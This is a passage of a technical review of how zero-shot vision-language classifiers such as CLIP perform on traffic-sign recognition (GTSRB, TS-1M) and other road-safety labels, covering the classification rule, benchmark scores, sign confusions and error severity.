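# Zero-shot vision-language classifiers on traffic signs and other road-safety classes: accuracy, prompt wording and verification

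## What is a zero-shot vision-language classifier, and how is one applied to traffic signs?

A zero-shot vision-language classifier sorts images into classes that a user supplies only as written descriptions, without being trained on labelled examples for that task. The user types descriptions such as "a photo of a stop sign" and "a photo of a yield sign", and the program picks the one that best fits the image. An ordinary image classifier must first be trained on labelled examples, such as a few hundred photographs of stop signs, each marked "stop".

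Such a classifier usually runs on a contrastive vision-language model, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder is a neural network that turns its input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. The best-known contrastive model is OpenAI's *CLIP*, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training. Generative vision-language models such as LLaVA instead take an image and a question and write an answer, so results for one kind of model do not apply to the other.

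### Contrastive training

CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text (*Transductive Zero-Shot and Few-Shot CLIP*, 2024). For each training batch of $N$ pairs, the encoders produce $N$ image embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_N$ and $N$ text embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_N$, and the training program computes the cosine similarity of every image embedding with every text embedding. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and for vectors of length 1 it is their dot product.

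Of the $N^2$ similarities, $N$ belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. The training objective, a contrastive loss, is low when each image lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. For image $i$ it is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s \cos(u_i, v_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s \cos(u_i, v_j))}$$

where $s$ is a scale factor that training adjusts along with the encoders. A second term swaps the roles, so that each caption must also pick out its own image. Over many batches both encoders shift until matching images and texts get similar vectors.

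This training procedure uses no list of classes, so any text can serve as a class afterwards. However, the loss separates a caption only from others in the same batch, and two captions that differ only in "60" and "80" will seldom be in the same batch. Training therefore does little to directly teach the encoders to distinguish such captions.

"Zero-shot" means that CLIP is trained without labels for the task, but its 400 million captioned training images almost certainly include many photographs of stop signs.

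### The classification rule

OpenAI published code for zero-shot classification alongside the model. With $K$ classes it amounts to six steps:

1. The image encoder embeds the image, and the program divides the embedding by its length. Call the result $z$.
2. For each class $k$ the user writes a prompt, usually by inserting the class name into a template such as "a photo of a …". The text encoder embeds the prompt, and the program again divides by the length, which gives $w_k$.
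3. The program takes the cosine of the image with each prompt, which is now the dot product $w_k \cdot z$.
4. It multiplies every cosine by 100.
5. It applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of them all, so that the results are positive and add up to 1.
6. It returns the class with the largest value.

In one formula, the probability that the program attaches to class $k$ is

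$$p_k = \frac{\exp(100\, w_k \cdot z)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(100\, w_j \cdot z)}$$

Steps 4 and 5 preserve the order of the scores, so they never change which prompt ranks first. If only the predicted class is needed, picking the prompt with the highest cosine similarity is enough.

The factor of 100 is the value of the scale $s$ at the end of CLIP's training. Its inverse, 0.01, is the temperature, and a low temperature turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability. As an invented example, suppose an image of a sign has cosines of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.21 with three prompts.

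| Prompt | Cosine | Cosine × 100 | Probability | Probability without the factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a stop sign" | 0.28 | 28 | 95.2% | 34.4% |
| "a photo of a no-entry sign" | 0.25 | 25 | 4.7% | 33.4% |
| "a photo of a yield sign" | 0.21 | 21 | 0.1% | 32.1% |

The margin, meaning the highest similarity minus the second-highest, is only 0.03. The classifier gives "stop" a probability of 95 per cent because of the scale factor, without which the three probabilities would be almost equal. Each 0.01 increase in the difference between two classes' cosine similarities multiplies the odds between them by $e$, about 2.7. If the no-entry prompt had scored 0.27 instead of 0.25, the probability of "stop" would have dropped to 73 per cent.

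Real outputs show the same pattern. In one of OpenAI's examples, CLIP gives an image 99.3 per cent for "a diagram" and 0.4 per cent for "a dog". The formula implies that the two cosines differ by about 0.055. In another example, "snake" gets 65 per cent and "turtle" 12 per cent, which implies a difference of roughly 0.017.

The percentages also depend on which other classes are on the list. If the winning cosine is again 0.28 but there are 42 rivals, all at 0.25, the margin is still 0.03 but the winner's probability is now 32 per cent. Since the probabilities must add up to 1 over the classes supplied, a photograph of a cow will also be labelled as a traffic sign if the list contains only signs. A figure of 95 per cent therefore compares one prompt with the others on the list, and the rule does not ensure that it matches how often such answers are right.

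### A linear classifier with weights written in words

If the vectors $w_1, \dots, w_K$ are the rows of a matrix $W$, the scores for all classes are $100\,Wz$. This is a linear classifier with no constant terms, usually called the zero-shot head. The boundary between classes $j$ and $k$ is the flat surface on which $(w_j - w_k) \cdot z = 0$.

An ordinary linear classifier gets its weights from labelled data. OpenAI also provides code for this variant, called a linear probe, which leaves CLIP's image encoder unchanged and fits a logistic regression to the embeddings of labelled training images. The zero-shot head has the same form and uses the same image embeddings, but the text encoder produces each row of $W$ from a prompt, so editing a prompt changes the classifier's weights. Once $W$ has been computed, the text encoder is no longer needed. The version of CLIP in those examples produces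 embeddings of 512 numbers, so the head for 43 signs has 22,016 numbers.

The classifier is linear only from the embedding onwards, since the image encoder that turns pixels into $z$ is a deep and highly non-linear network. The linear last step still puts an exact limit on the margin between two classes, which cannot exceed the length of $w_j - w_k$ for any image. When two prompts have nearly the same embedding, the classifier can therefore separate their signs only by a small margin. The effect of prompt wording and the proofs about these classifiers, both discussed later, depend on this linear structure.

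### The German benchmark

Researchers most often test sign classifiers on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues presented in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (2011) as the basis of a machine-learning competition. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page, each image is a cut-out of a single sign with a border of about 10 per cent around it. The benchmark therefore tests only classification, not finding the sign in the full camera picture. Images range from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels, and CLIP's preprocessing resizes them all to one fixed size, so the smallest signs are enlarged and blurry when they reach the encoder.

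To build the dataset, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, recorded about ten hours of daytime video on German roads and labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. Driving past a sign produces a series of images, called a track. The team discarded tracks with fewer than 30 images, then classes with fewer than nine tracks, and took 30 evenly spaced images from each remaining track. That left 51,840 images in 43 classes. *Improved Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Algorithm for Intelligent Vehicles* counts one fewer in the released files, 51,839, with 39,209 for training and 12,630 for testing. All images of a physical sign are in either the training set or the test set. At 30 images per sign, the test set shows only 421 different signs.

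Class sizes are very uneven. *A lightweight network architecture for traffic sign recognition* gives a range of 210 to 2,250 images per class, which must refer to the training part, since nine tracks of 30 images already make 270. Stallkamp and colleagues note that speed limits account for a third of all images, so overall accuracy depends heavily on them. Speed limits are also hard to tell apart. The best trained classifier in the 2011 competition got 99.46 per cent of the test images right. The competition's trained classifiers mostly confused speed limits with one another and triangular warning signs with one another, getting the shape right but the number or icon wrong.

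### Forty-three numbers without names

GTSRB's annotation files lack the English class names that a zero-shot test needs. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik, the files give the file name, the image size, the position of the sign and a number called ClassId. The numbers follow the order of a chart of sign pictures. An ordinary classifier doesn't need names because it only has to output "14" for a stop sign, but a zero-shot classifier's text encoder can't do anything useful with that number.

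So someone has to write the 43 class names, and people write different ones. For class 9, a prompt list that circulates with CLIP has "red and white circle red car and black car no passing", while Johns (2025), in *GTSRB Visual Key*, has "No passing". Both names give the sign's meaning, but only the first also describes its appearance. The two lists produce different matrices $W$, and therefore different classifiers, even with the same copy of CLIP. A zero-shot accuracy on GTSRB is the accuracy of a model together with a list of names, so a paper that omits its list describes the classifier incompletely. How much the choice of names and templates changes the score has to be measured.

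*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 traffic sign datasets and found that half, including GTSRB, come without semantic class names.

### What is at stake, and why zero-shot appeals

Confusing two traffic signs can change how a vehicle drives. A car that reads "80" on a sign that limits it to 30 may speed up, and one that mistakes a yield sign for a priority-road sign may enter a junction without giving way. Atif, Zoppi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that misclassifying even a single sign may be a severe hazard. GTSRB's scoring counts every error equally, whether the classifier mistakes a speed limit of 100 for 120 or a stop sign for the end of a restriction.

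Zero-shot classifiers are useful for classes that labelled datasets leave out. GTSRB, for example, excludes 27 of the 70 sign classes its team encountered in ten hours of driving, largely because the cameras had passed too few of those signs. A classifier trained on GTSRB has no output for the excluded classes. A rare sign can be added to a zero-shot classifier by writing a sentence, without collecting or labelling any images.

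New countries pose a similar problem, because sign designs and languages vary. Zhao and colleagues report that models trained on one region's signs often do much worse on another's, even where the category is nominally the same. *TSCLIP* (2024), a sign-recognition system based on CLIP, was built in the hope that knowledge of what signs mean would transfer between regions better than knowledge of what they look like in one place. Its developers fine-tuned CLIP on labelled images of 46 sign categories from ten existing datasets, and blended the result of each training round with the original zero-shot model to preserve its breadth. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how CLIP performs on signs without such training. The same applies to the strong results Zhao and colleagues report for CLIP on unfamiliar regions, since they first trained it on signs from other datasets.

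### Testing, certification and formal verification

There are three ways to seek assurance about such a classifier's answers before letting it influence a vehicle. Testing means running the classifier on labelled images and counting the errors, which gives statistical evidence about images like those in the test. Certification means computing, for a particular image, a certified radius, which is a distance within which no change to the image can alter the predicted class. Formal verification means stating exactly what the classifier must do on a whole set of inputs, then either proving mathematically that it does so on every one of them or finding a counterexample.

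Only testing routinely compares a classifier's answers with the correct labels. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a priority-road sign, the certified radius around that image can still be large, but it guarantees only that the wrong answer does not change within it. A formal proof shows that a stated property, the specification, holds for a given set of inputs. For a zero-shot classifier, those inputs can be images or embeddings. If they are images, the proof has to follow them through the entire image encoder. Proving the property for embeddings is far easier because it involves only the linear head, but it doesn't show which embeddings real photographs produce.

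## How accurately do they recognise traffic signs, and which signs do they confuse?

The first zero-shot scores on GTSRB come from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP and tested it on more than 30 image datasets. CLIP did well on photographs of everyday things. Its best version matched ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the 1,000 object classes of the ImageNet benchmark, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. But Radford and colleagues list recognising German traffic signs among the tasks on which zero-shot CLIP is "quite weak", along with counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car. They add that people with no special training can do several of these tasks robustly, including recognising traffic signs.

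### The 2021 scores

Radford and colleagues scored CLIP on GTSRB in two ways. One was the zero-shot test, with a prompt for each of the 43 signs. The other was a linear probe, fitted to 26,640 labelled sign images. These are the results for five versions of CLIP, in per cent:

| CLIP version | ImageNet, zero-shot | MNIST, zero-shot | GTSRB, zero-shot | GTSRB, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN101 | 62.2 | 59.3 | 38.3 | 82.4 |
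| RN50x4 | 65.8 | 75.2 | 35.7 | 85.5 |
| RN50x16 | 70.5 | 80.0 | 39.6 | 89.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.6 | 56.0 | 43.3 | 86.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3 | 87.2 | 50.3 | 92.5 |

RN stands for ResNet, a convolutional network, and x4 or x16 gives its approximate compute relative to ResNet-50. ViT stands for vision transformer, B and L stand for base and large, and the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches the network cuts the image into. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, relevant here because speed-limit signs show numbers.

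A program that always answered with the most common sign would get about 6 per cent right, so CLIP has clearly learned something about road signs from captions. With prompts alone, it did at least as well on these signs as a classifier trained on one labelled photograph per class. Radford and colleagues found that such a classifier beat zero-shot CLIP on only two datasets, one of flowers and one of satellite images. But even the best version in the table gets about half the signs wrong. The best trained classifier in the 2011 competition got 99.46 per cent right, and the people Stallkamp and colleagues tested on GTSRB averaged about 98.8 per cent.

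The linear probe is the more informative comparison, because it uses the same image encoder. ViT-L/14 extracts enough from the pictures for a linear rule to identify 92.5 per cent of the signs, while the linear rule that the prompts produce identifies 50.3 per cent. On most datasets the difference between the two is 10 to 25 points. On GTSRB it exceeds 40 points for every version in the table, and larger encoders hardly reduce it. (The comparison is slightly loose. For the ViT versions, Radford and colleagues fitted the probe to the vectors just before the encoder's final projection, so it had a little more to work with than any prompt could.)

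The team had to write its own class names for the German traffic signs.

### Later contrastive models

Researchers have since trained much larger contrastive models on much more data. OpenCLIP is an open-source reimplementation of CLIP, and EVA-CLIP is a family of models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. *EVA-CLIP-18B* (2024) reports zero-shot GTSRB scores for both. *SuperCLIP* (2025), which adds a simple classification task to contrastive training, reports scores for its own models.

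| Model | ImageNet, zero-shot | GTSRB, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.3 | 50.3 |
| SuperCLIP-L | 70.2 | 49.1 |
| EVA-01-CLIP-g/14 | 78.5 | 49.3 |
| OpenCLIP-G/14 | 80.4 | 62.7 |
| EVA-01-CLIP-g/14+ | 79.3 | 66.5 |
| EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+ | 82.1 | 67.7 |

The OpenAI, OpenCLIP and EVA models in this table all take images of 224 by 224 pixels.

Larger models have narrowed the gap between zero-shot and supervised classifiers but haven't closed it. EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+ has about five billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 2021, yet it misclassifies 32% of signs zero-shot. A linear probe on the OpenAI model misclassifies 7–8%, and the winner of the 2011 competition misclassified less than 1%.

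Size alone doesn't explain the gains either, since the two EVA-01 models differ by 17 points even though their image encoders are the same size. The plus version has a larger text encoder and was trained on far more data. *LR0.FM* (2025), a benchmark of zero-shot classification on low-resolution images, lists training sets of 400 million to two billion pairs for the EVA family, and the plus version is at the upper end. The extra data is the more likely cause, because Radford and colleagues found CLIP fairly insensitive to the size of the text encoder, and *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), which includes GTSRB among its test sets, reports that a larger text encoder can even lower zero-shot performance.

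Further training on captioned images also helps a small model, though modestly. In *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), training OpenAI's ViT-B/32 further on CC12M, a public set of about 12 million captioned web images, raises its accuracy on GTSRB from 41.1 per cent to between 43.5 and 46.7 per cent, depending on the loss function. The result is still zero-shot because the extra data has captions but no GTSRB labels.

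A model's ImageNet score is a poor guide to its score on traffic signs. One of the smaller *SuperCLIP* models scores 30.1 per cent on ImageNet and 38.8 per cent on GTSRB. OpenAI's RN101 scores twice as high on ImageNet but half a percentage point lower on GTSRB.

Differences of a few points between papers mean little, because the prompts vary. OpenAI published its GTSRB class names and prompt templates, and later evaluations often reuse them or an edited copy. *SuperCLIP* uses the LAION CLIP Benchmark, an open-source test suite that includes its own names and templates. The set-up can change accuracy by more than four points on ImageNet, where Radford and colleagues report 75.3 per cent for ViT-L/14 and 68.6 for ViT-B/16, while *MIEB* (2025), a large benchmark of image embeddings, reports 71.2 and 64.0.

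Google's SigLIP learned from about ten billion image-text pairs, and it clearly beats CLIP on some other tasks that depend on fine detail. In *MIEB*, the base-size SigLIP identifies 90.8 per cent of car models and 43.9 per cent of aircraft types, compared with 63.5 and 24.9 per cent for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. It is unclear whether that lead carries over to traffic signs, because the table covers cars, aircraft, pets and birds but no signs. The only hint above comes from the CC12M experiment, where the SigLIP loss gave the smallest of the three gains.

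### A million signs from around the world

Zhao and colleagues' dataset, TS-1M, is a far broader test than GTSRB. It merges published datasets with other public images into 454 categories: 111 restrictions, 91 prohibitions, 124 warnings, 127 guidance signs and one class for everything else. About 293,000 of its 1,267,558 images are altered copies, for example rotated or blurred. They kept each original and its copies on the same side of the training/test split, so no test image is a variant of a training image.

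They then trained 19 models on it, including CLIP ViT-B/16, which they trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training images). CLIP's scores in the table below therefore come from a fine-tuned model and are not zero-shot results.

| Test, top answer correct (%) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 without text | ConvNeXt | CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 454 classes | 92.6 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
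| Held-out datasets, average of ten | 89.0 | 88.6 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| Classes with fewer than 40 test images | 83.8 | 83.1 | 87.8 | 92.9 |
| Crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels | 87.7 | 86.2 | 90.9 | 93.1 |

ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was the best of the ordinary supervised models. All three models without text started from weights trained on ImageNet.

In the held-out test, Zhao and colleagues trained every model afresh for each of ten target datasets, leaving out all images from that dataset. For the nine targets that come from a single region, they also removed all other images from that region. CLIP scored highest on nine of the ten targets, in some cases by a wide margin. On Polish signs, it scored 97.2 per cent and ResNet-50 scored 84.6 per cent.

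The exception was GTSRB, where CLIP scored 94.3 per cent, ResNet-50 94.9 and SimCLR, a network pretrained on images without labels, 95.0. German signs may be easy to classify in this test because the training data excludes Germany but could still include similar signs from Belgium or Poland.

The "rare" classes are also not very rare. Every class has about 4.4 training images per test image, so a class with just under 40 test images had about 170 for training. The result shows that CLIP needs fewer examples than the other models, but not that it can do without them.

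The closest comparison in the table is between the two versions of ViT-B/16, whose image encoders have the same design. The version that started from CLIP's weights and kept the text encoder scores 5 points higher on held-out datasets, 7 on tiny images and nearly 10 on rare classes. Pretraining on captions is therefore a better starting point for a sign classifier than pretraining on ImageNet labels, but Zhao and colleagues do not credit the text alone, since the models also differ in pretraining data and in how they were adapted. CLIP's 400 million pretraining images may also include signs from the regions that the test holds out.

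Zhao and colleagues also ran CLIP on the 454 classes without fine-tuning. It got 6.6 per cent right with class names as prompts, and 9.7 per cent with descriptions of the scene and the traffic rule added. Random guessing would get 0.2 per cent. The same version of CLIP scores 43.3 per cent on GTSRB, so a zero-shot score on 43 German signs is a poor predictor of accuracy on a list ten times as long with many near-duplicates and several languages.

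Fine-tuning on class names raises accuracy from 6.6 to 95.5 per cent, but it also makes the model depend on the prompts it was trained with. When Zhao and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the longer descriptions that had helped the zero-shot model, its accuracy fell to 67.4 per cent.

### Generative models on other sign tasks

Generative models have mostly been tested on different sign tasks, so their scores can't be ranked with those above. TS-1M again comes closest to a shared test. On it LLaVA, with no training on signs, scored 10.6 per cent with class names and 17.2 per cent with full descriptions. LLaVA was also slower than CLIP, classifying eight images a second compared with 294 on the same graphics card.

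*SignRAG* (Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and a GPT-5 model on identifying the 303 regulatory sign designs in Ohio's official manual. Both scored under 10 per cent. The official sign codes probably account for much of the difficulty, because a model may interpret a sign correctly but be unable to give its number in the manual.

In their own system, Gemini describes the sign in words, a database returns the five reference designs with the most similar descriptions, and a language model picks one of the five. This raised the score to 95.6 per cent on the clean designs, which also make up the database, and to 82.5 per cent on 181 signs filmed from a car. For the filmed signs, the correct design was among the five candidates 96.5 per cent of the time, so most errors came from the final choice between similar signs.

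SignRAG avoids the hardest part of GTSRB, which is telling speed limits apart. To make descriptions match, Zhu and colleagues told Gemini to replace variable content with placeholders, so a limit of 50 becomes "two-digit number". Their system therefore puts a 30 sign and an 80 sign in the same class, although GTSRB separates them.

In *SignReasoner*, Wang, Lin and Zhao (2026) tested models on 195 complex Chinese signs, such as boards that assign a direction and a vehicle type to each of six lanes. GTSRB has no comparable signs. A human judge accepted a description only if every element was right. The best model without extra training, InternVL3-78B, described 68.0 per cent of the signs correctly, and the smallest InternVL3 tested described 54.1 per cent correctly. Typical mistakes involved layout and direction, such as the wrong number of arrows, the wrong type of arrow, or a U-turn ban attached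 to the wrong lane.

### Which signs get mixed up

Papers usually report zero-shot accuracy on GTSRB as a single percentage, with no breakdown by class. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* also reports top-five accuracy. In its results, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 ranks the correct sign first for 41.1 per cent of images and among the top five for 65.9 per cent.

CLIP ViT-B/32 misclassifies at least 38 per cent of the GTSRB images that don't show speed limits, so misreading the number on speed-limit signs can't explain all its errors. Speed limits make up a third of the images. Even if the model got every one of them wrong, they would account for only 33 of its 59 errors per 100 images, leaving at least 26 errors among the other 67 images. For 34 images in 100, the right sign isn't even among the model's top five of 43, so many of its errors are not near misses.

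The best later model, EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+, scores 67.7 per cent, about what a classifier would get if it recognised every sign except the speed limits. For this model, misread digits on speed-limit signs could therefore explain all the errors, although the score alone doesn't show that they do.

Signs with similar class names may also be hard to tell apart. *Defuse* (2021), a paper on debugging classifiers, lists the class names for GTSRB. Eight are "Speed limit" followed by a number, two are "Dangerous curve to the left" and "Dangerous curve to the right", and "No passing" appears both on its own and with "for vehicles over 3.5 metric tons". Such prompts share nearly all their words, so their text embeddings are probably close together, which would keep the margins between these signs small.

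Many training pipelines flip images at random, which teaches a network to ignore the difference between left and right. Radford and colleagues used only random cropping, so CLIP's training did not actively teach it to ignore that difference. This is mildly encouraging, but a per-class table would be needed to establish how often CLIP swaps the two curve signs.

Classifiers trained on labelled signs show which signs are hard to tell apart, such as the speed limits that the 2011 competitors got wrong. In *Optimized Detection and Classification on GTRSB* (2024), a convolutional network correctly classifies 99.0 per cent of signs for a speed limit of 30 and 98.7 per cent for 50, but only 94.4 per cent for 60 and 94.6 per cent for 80. The lower scores are consistent with the network confusing 6 and 8, but they don't show which wrong answers it gave.

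Accuracy also varies by pictogram. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) grades images into five levels. On one set of Austrian pictograms, accuracy between the first and fifth levels drops from 98.3 to 92.3 per cent for the wrong-way-driver sign, but only from 98.7 to 97.3 per cent for the slippery-road sign.

Similar signs are also a known problem for generative models. The method in *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024), which covers GTSRB and four other datasets, gives the model descriptions of how each sign differs from its lookalikes. Experts had to choose the lookalikes by hand, which the paper lists as a limitation.

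### Why it happens

Researchers and critics have suggested several explanations: captions seldom name signs, the images are small and blurry, the models recognise digits poorly, and some class vectors attract too many images. The published numbers are enough to test each one at least roughly.

The best-supported explanation is that captions describing traffic signs are rare in the training data. Radford and colleagues also trained a small CLIP on about 15 million image-text pairs, a fraction of the full data. On GTSRB, its linear probe reached 72.5 per cent accuracy, but its zero-shot accuracy was 7.0 per cent, barely above always guessing the most common sign. The image encoder had learned to tell most signs apart, but the model could barely match them to the prompts.

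The way the team collected CLIP's data also suggests that training rarely required the model to separate "60" from "80". They searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries, drawn mainly from English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. If "speed limit" was a query and reached that cap, a training batch of 32,768 pairs would contain one or two such captions on average, unless other queries brought in more. Many of those captions would give no number.

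Some signs are also hard to name. *CyCLIP* (2022), which introduces a variant of CLIP, leaves GTSRB out of its zero-shot tests on the grounds that classes defined by colour, shape and a sign number have no simple caption.

The TS-1M result also fits this explanation. Training on labelled signs from outside Germany raised the accuracy of the same version of CLIP on GTSRB from 43.3 to 94.3 per cent. The model had lacked training in matching sign names to sign images, and that training did not require German photographs.

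Low resolution can explain only a small part of the errors, because the linear probe classifies 92.5 per cent of the same blurry images correctly. A larger input doesn't help much, since enlarging a 30-pixel sign adds no detail. RN50x16 takes images of 384 by 384 pixels and scores 39.6 per cent, against 38.3 per cent for RN101 at 224 by 224.

The fine-tuned CLIP scores only 2 points lower on TS-1M's smallest crops than on the whole test set, and ResNet-50 scores 5 points lower. However, the probe and the fine-tuned model were both trained on small sign images, while a prompt such as "a photo of a stop sign" may match a sharp photograph better than a blurred one. Blur could therefore lower the zero-shot classifier's accuracy more than the probe's.

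CLIP's digit recognition is patchy. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* reports that ViT-B/32 scores 69.6 per cent on MNIST and 38.2 per cent on SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. But this doesn't explain the overall score on signs, because models that are better with digits aren't better with signs. In the 2021 table, ViT-B/16 has the lowest MNIST score and the second-highest GTSRB score. EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+ scores 74.7 per cent on MNIST, well below the 87.2 of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, yet it leads by 17 points on signs. Poor digit recognition may still explain much of the confusion among speed limits, since MNIST's handwritten digits are an imperfect stand-in for printed ones.

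The remaining candidate is a class vector that attracts too many images. Let $\mu$ be the average embedding of all the sign images. The score of class $k$ on an image $z$ splits into two parts:

$$w_k \cdot z = w_k \cdot \mu + w_k \cdot (z - \mu)$$

The first part is the same for every image. It favours classes whose prompts happen to lie near the average sign photograph. When winning margins are only 0.02 or 0.03, an advantage of that size can determine which class is chosen.

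In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related effect. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, and some methods try to bring them closer together. The simplest method takes the vector $g$ from the average text embedding to the average image embedding, then adds $\alpha g$ to every text embedding and subtracts it from every image embedding, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the new score, the only added term that depends on the class is $-\alpha\, g \cdot w_k$. This term is the same for every image, so the correction always favours the same classes.

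On ten datasets, with $\alpha$ deliberately set too high, this term had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of images assigned to each class. It also correlated with the number of previously correct answers that switched to that class. Sato and colleagues thus show that constant offsets can pull predictions towards a few classes. They did not test GTSRB, and their offsets came from a correction that ordinary zero-shot classifiers don't apply.

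The GTSRB results are only weak evidence that the classifier treats signs unevenly. ViT-B/32 gets 41.1 per cent of images right, but its average over the 43 classes, with each class counting equally, is 33.8 per cent. It therefore does better on common signs than on rare ones, although it wasn't told which were common. This could happen if it over-predicts a few classes that happen to be large, or if familiar signs have better captions. On TS-1M the pattern is reversed, with zero-shot CLIP getting 6.6 per cent of images right and averaging 9.2 per cent over classes. Anyone with the predictions could quickly settle whether the classifier over-predicts some classes by comparing how often it gives each label with how often that sign occurs.

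### Equal accuracy, unequal danger

An accuracy figure counts all these confusions equally, even though some are more dangerous than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades every possible mistake on GTSRB as 0, 1 or 2, with 2 the most dangerous. Mistaking a 30 sign for a 20 gets a 1, and mistaking it for an 80 gets a 2.

| Answer to a 30 sign | Severity | Classifier A | Classifier B |
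|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (correct) | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 20 | 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 80 | 2 | 10 | 90 |
| Accuracy | | 90% | 90% |
| Total severity | | 110 | 190 |
| Total if the 80 error counts 20 | | 290 | 1,810 |

In general, if $n_{jk}$ is the number of images of sign $j$ that get the label $k$, and $c_{jk}$ is the cost of that mistake, the average cost over $N$ images is

$$C = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j,k} n_{jk}\, c_{jk}$$

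Accuracy gives every mistake the same penalty. The result depends heavily on the penalties chosen, as the last row of the table shows, and the published matrix is only one of many possible choices. It assigns a penalty of 2 both to mistaking an 80 sign for a 30 and to the reverse, although braking to 30 on a fast road and driving at 80 past a school are different dangers.

The seriousness of each mistake can also change which answer is best. Suppose a classifier gives "80" a probability of 60 per cent and "30" a probability of 40 per cent, and that mistaking a 30 for an 80 carries a loss of 20, while the opposite mistake carries a loss of 2. The expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8 for answering "80" and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for answering "30", so "30" is much safer even though it is less probable. This only works if the probabilities are roughly right, and CLIP's percentages depend on its scale factor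 and on the list of classes.

*Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025) measured the severity of CLIP's mistakes on five datasets, none of traffic signs. Liang and Davis arranged the classes in a tree and counted a mistake as worse the further up one must go to find a category that contains both the correct class and the predicted one. One of their methods adjusts CLIP's answers by expected cost, much as in the example above. On photographs of food, it raised accuracy only from 93.86 to 93.87 per cent and lowered average severity only from 2.45 to 2.42. They had more success with prompts that describe how a class differs from its neighbours in the tree.

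A tree of this kind would be a bad measure of danger for road signs. Any sensible tree would put the 30 and 80 signs side by side under "speed limits", so confusing them would count as the mildest possible error.

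## How well do they recognise other road-safety categories?

Each GTSRB image shows a single sign, but many other road-safety categories describe the whole scene or part of it, such as fog, dusk, a motorway, a pedestrian in dark clothes, a traffic jam or a cracked road surface. An automated vehicle may drive itself only under stated conditions, known as its operational design domain. To show that a pedestrian detector works throughout that domain, engineers must know which test images show rain, darkness or children, but few driving datasets record this. Labelling by hand is slow, so several research groups have written the categories as prompts and used CLIP to label the images.

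### Weather, time of day and road type

Weather and time of day should be the easiest categories, because rain or darkness changes the whole picture and people often mention them in captions. *AtteConDA* (2026), a system for generating synthetic images, uses CLIP to label each image as clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy or foggy, and separately as day, twilight or night. But published zero-shot scores for contrastive models on these categories are scarce, so it is hard to say how often such labels are right.

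Elhenawy, Ashqar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, report an F1 score of 91.1 per cent with CLIP on driving video from the San Francisco Bay Area, labelled for weather, road type, intersections and more. (F1 combines precision, the share of positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found.) The result is not zero-shot, because their system classifies each new frame by a majority vote among the labelled frames with the closest embeddings and uses no class prompts. The 91.1 per cent also comes from a ViT-L/14 that they had fine-tuned on labelled frames.

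*Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models* (Torneiro, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025), a review of 32 studies, cites zero-shot F1 scores of 0.82 for residential areas and 0.72 for commercial ones. The scores come from UrbanCLIP, which uses street-view photographs to classify the type of area a road runs through. It translates each area type into visible objects, drawn from a list of 354 object types.

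*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested four generative models on 232 driving conditions, with ten images per condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall recall, at 0.73. On the 12 weather conditions, recall was 0.69 for Gemini, 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for Llama 4 Maverick, so weather was not clearly easier than signs. The prompts asked for fine distinctions, such as between moderate and heavy rain or between hail and sleet. Choosing between "rainy" and "clear" is presumably much easier.

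These models are no longer current, and newer ones may do better. Ünal and colleagues judged 0.73 too low for use on board without other checks, because a missed condition could let the vehicle switch to automated driving where it isn't safe. They consider that score adequate for checking routes in advance, with people reviewing the output.

### Pedestrians and their attributes

An early test of CLIP as a labeller for driving data concerned people. A pedestrian detector may miss some kinds of pedestrian more often than others, and finding out requires labels for age, clothing and so on. Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*, tried to produce such labels with CLIP ViT-B/32. They used four sets of images:

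- CelebA, with 202,599 portraits of celebrities
- 19,090 pedestrians cut out of scenes from the driving simulator Carla
- 60 pedestrians from Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes
- 63 pedestrians from RailSem19, a set of views from trains and trams
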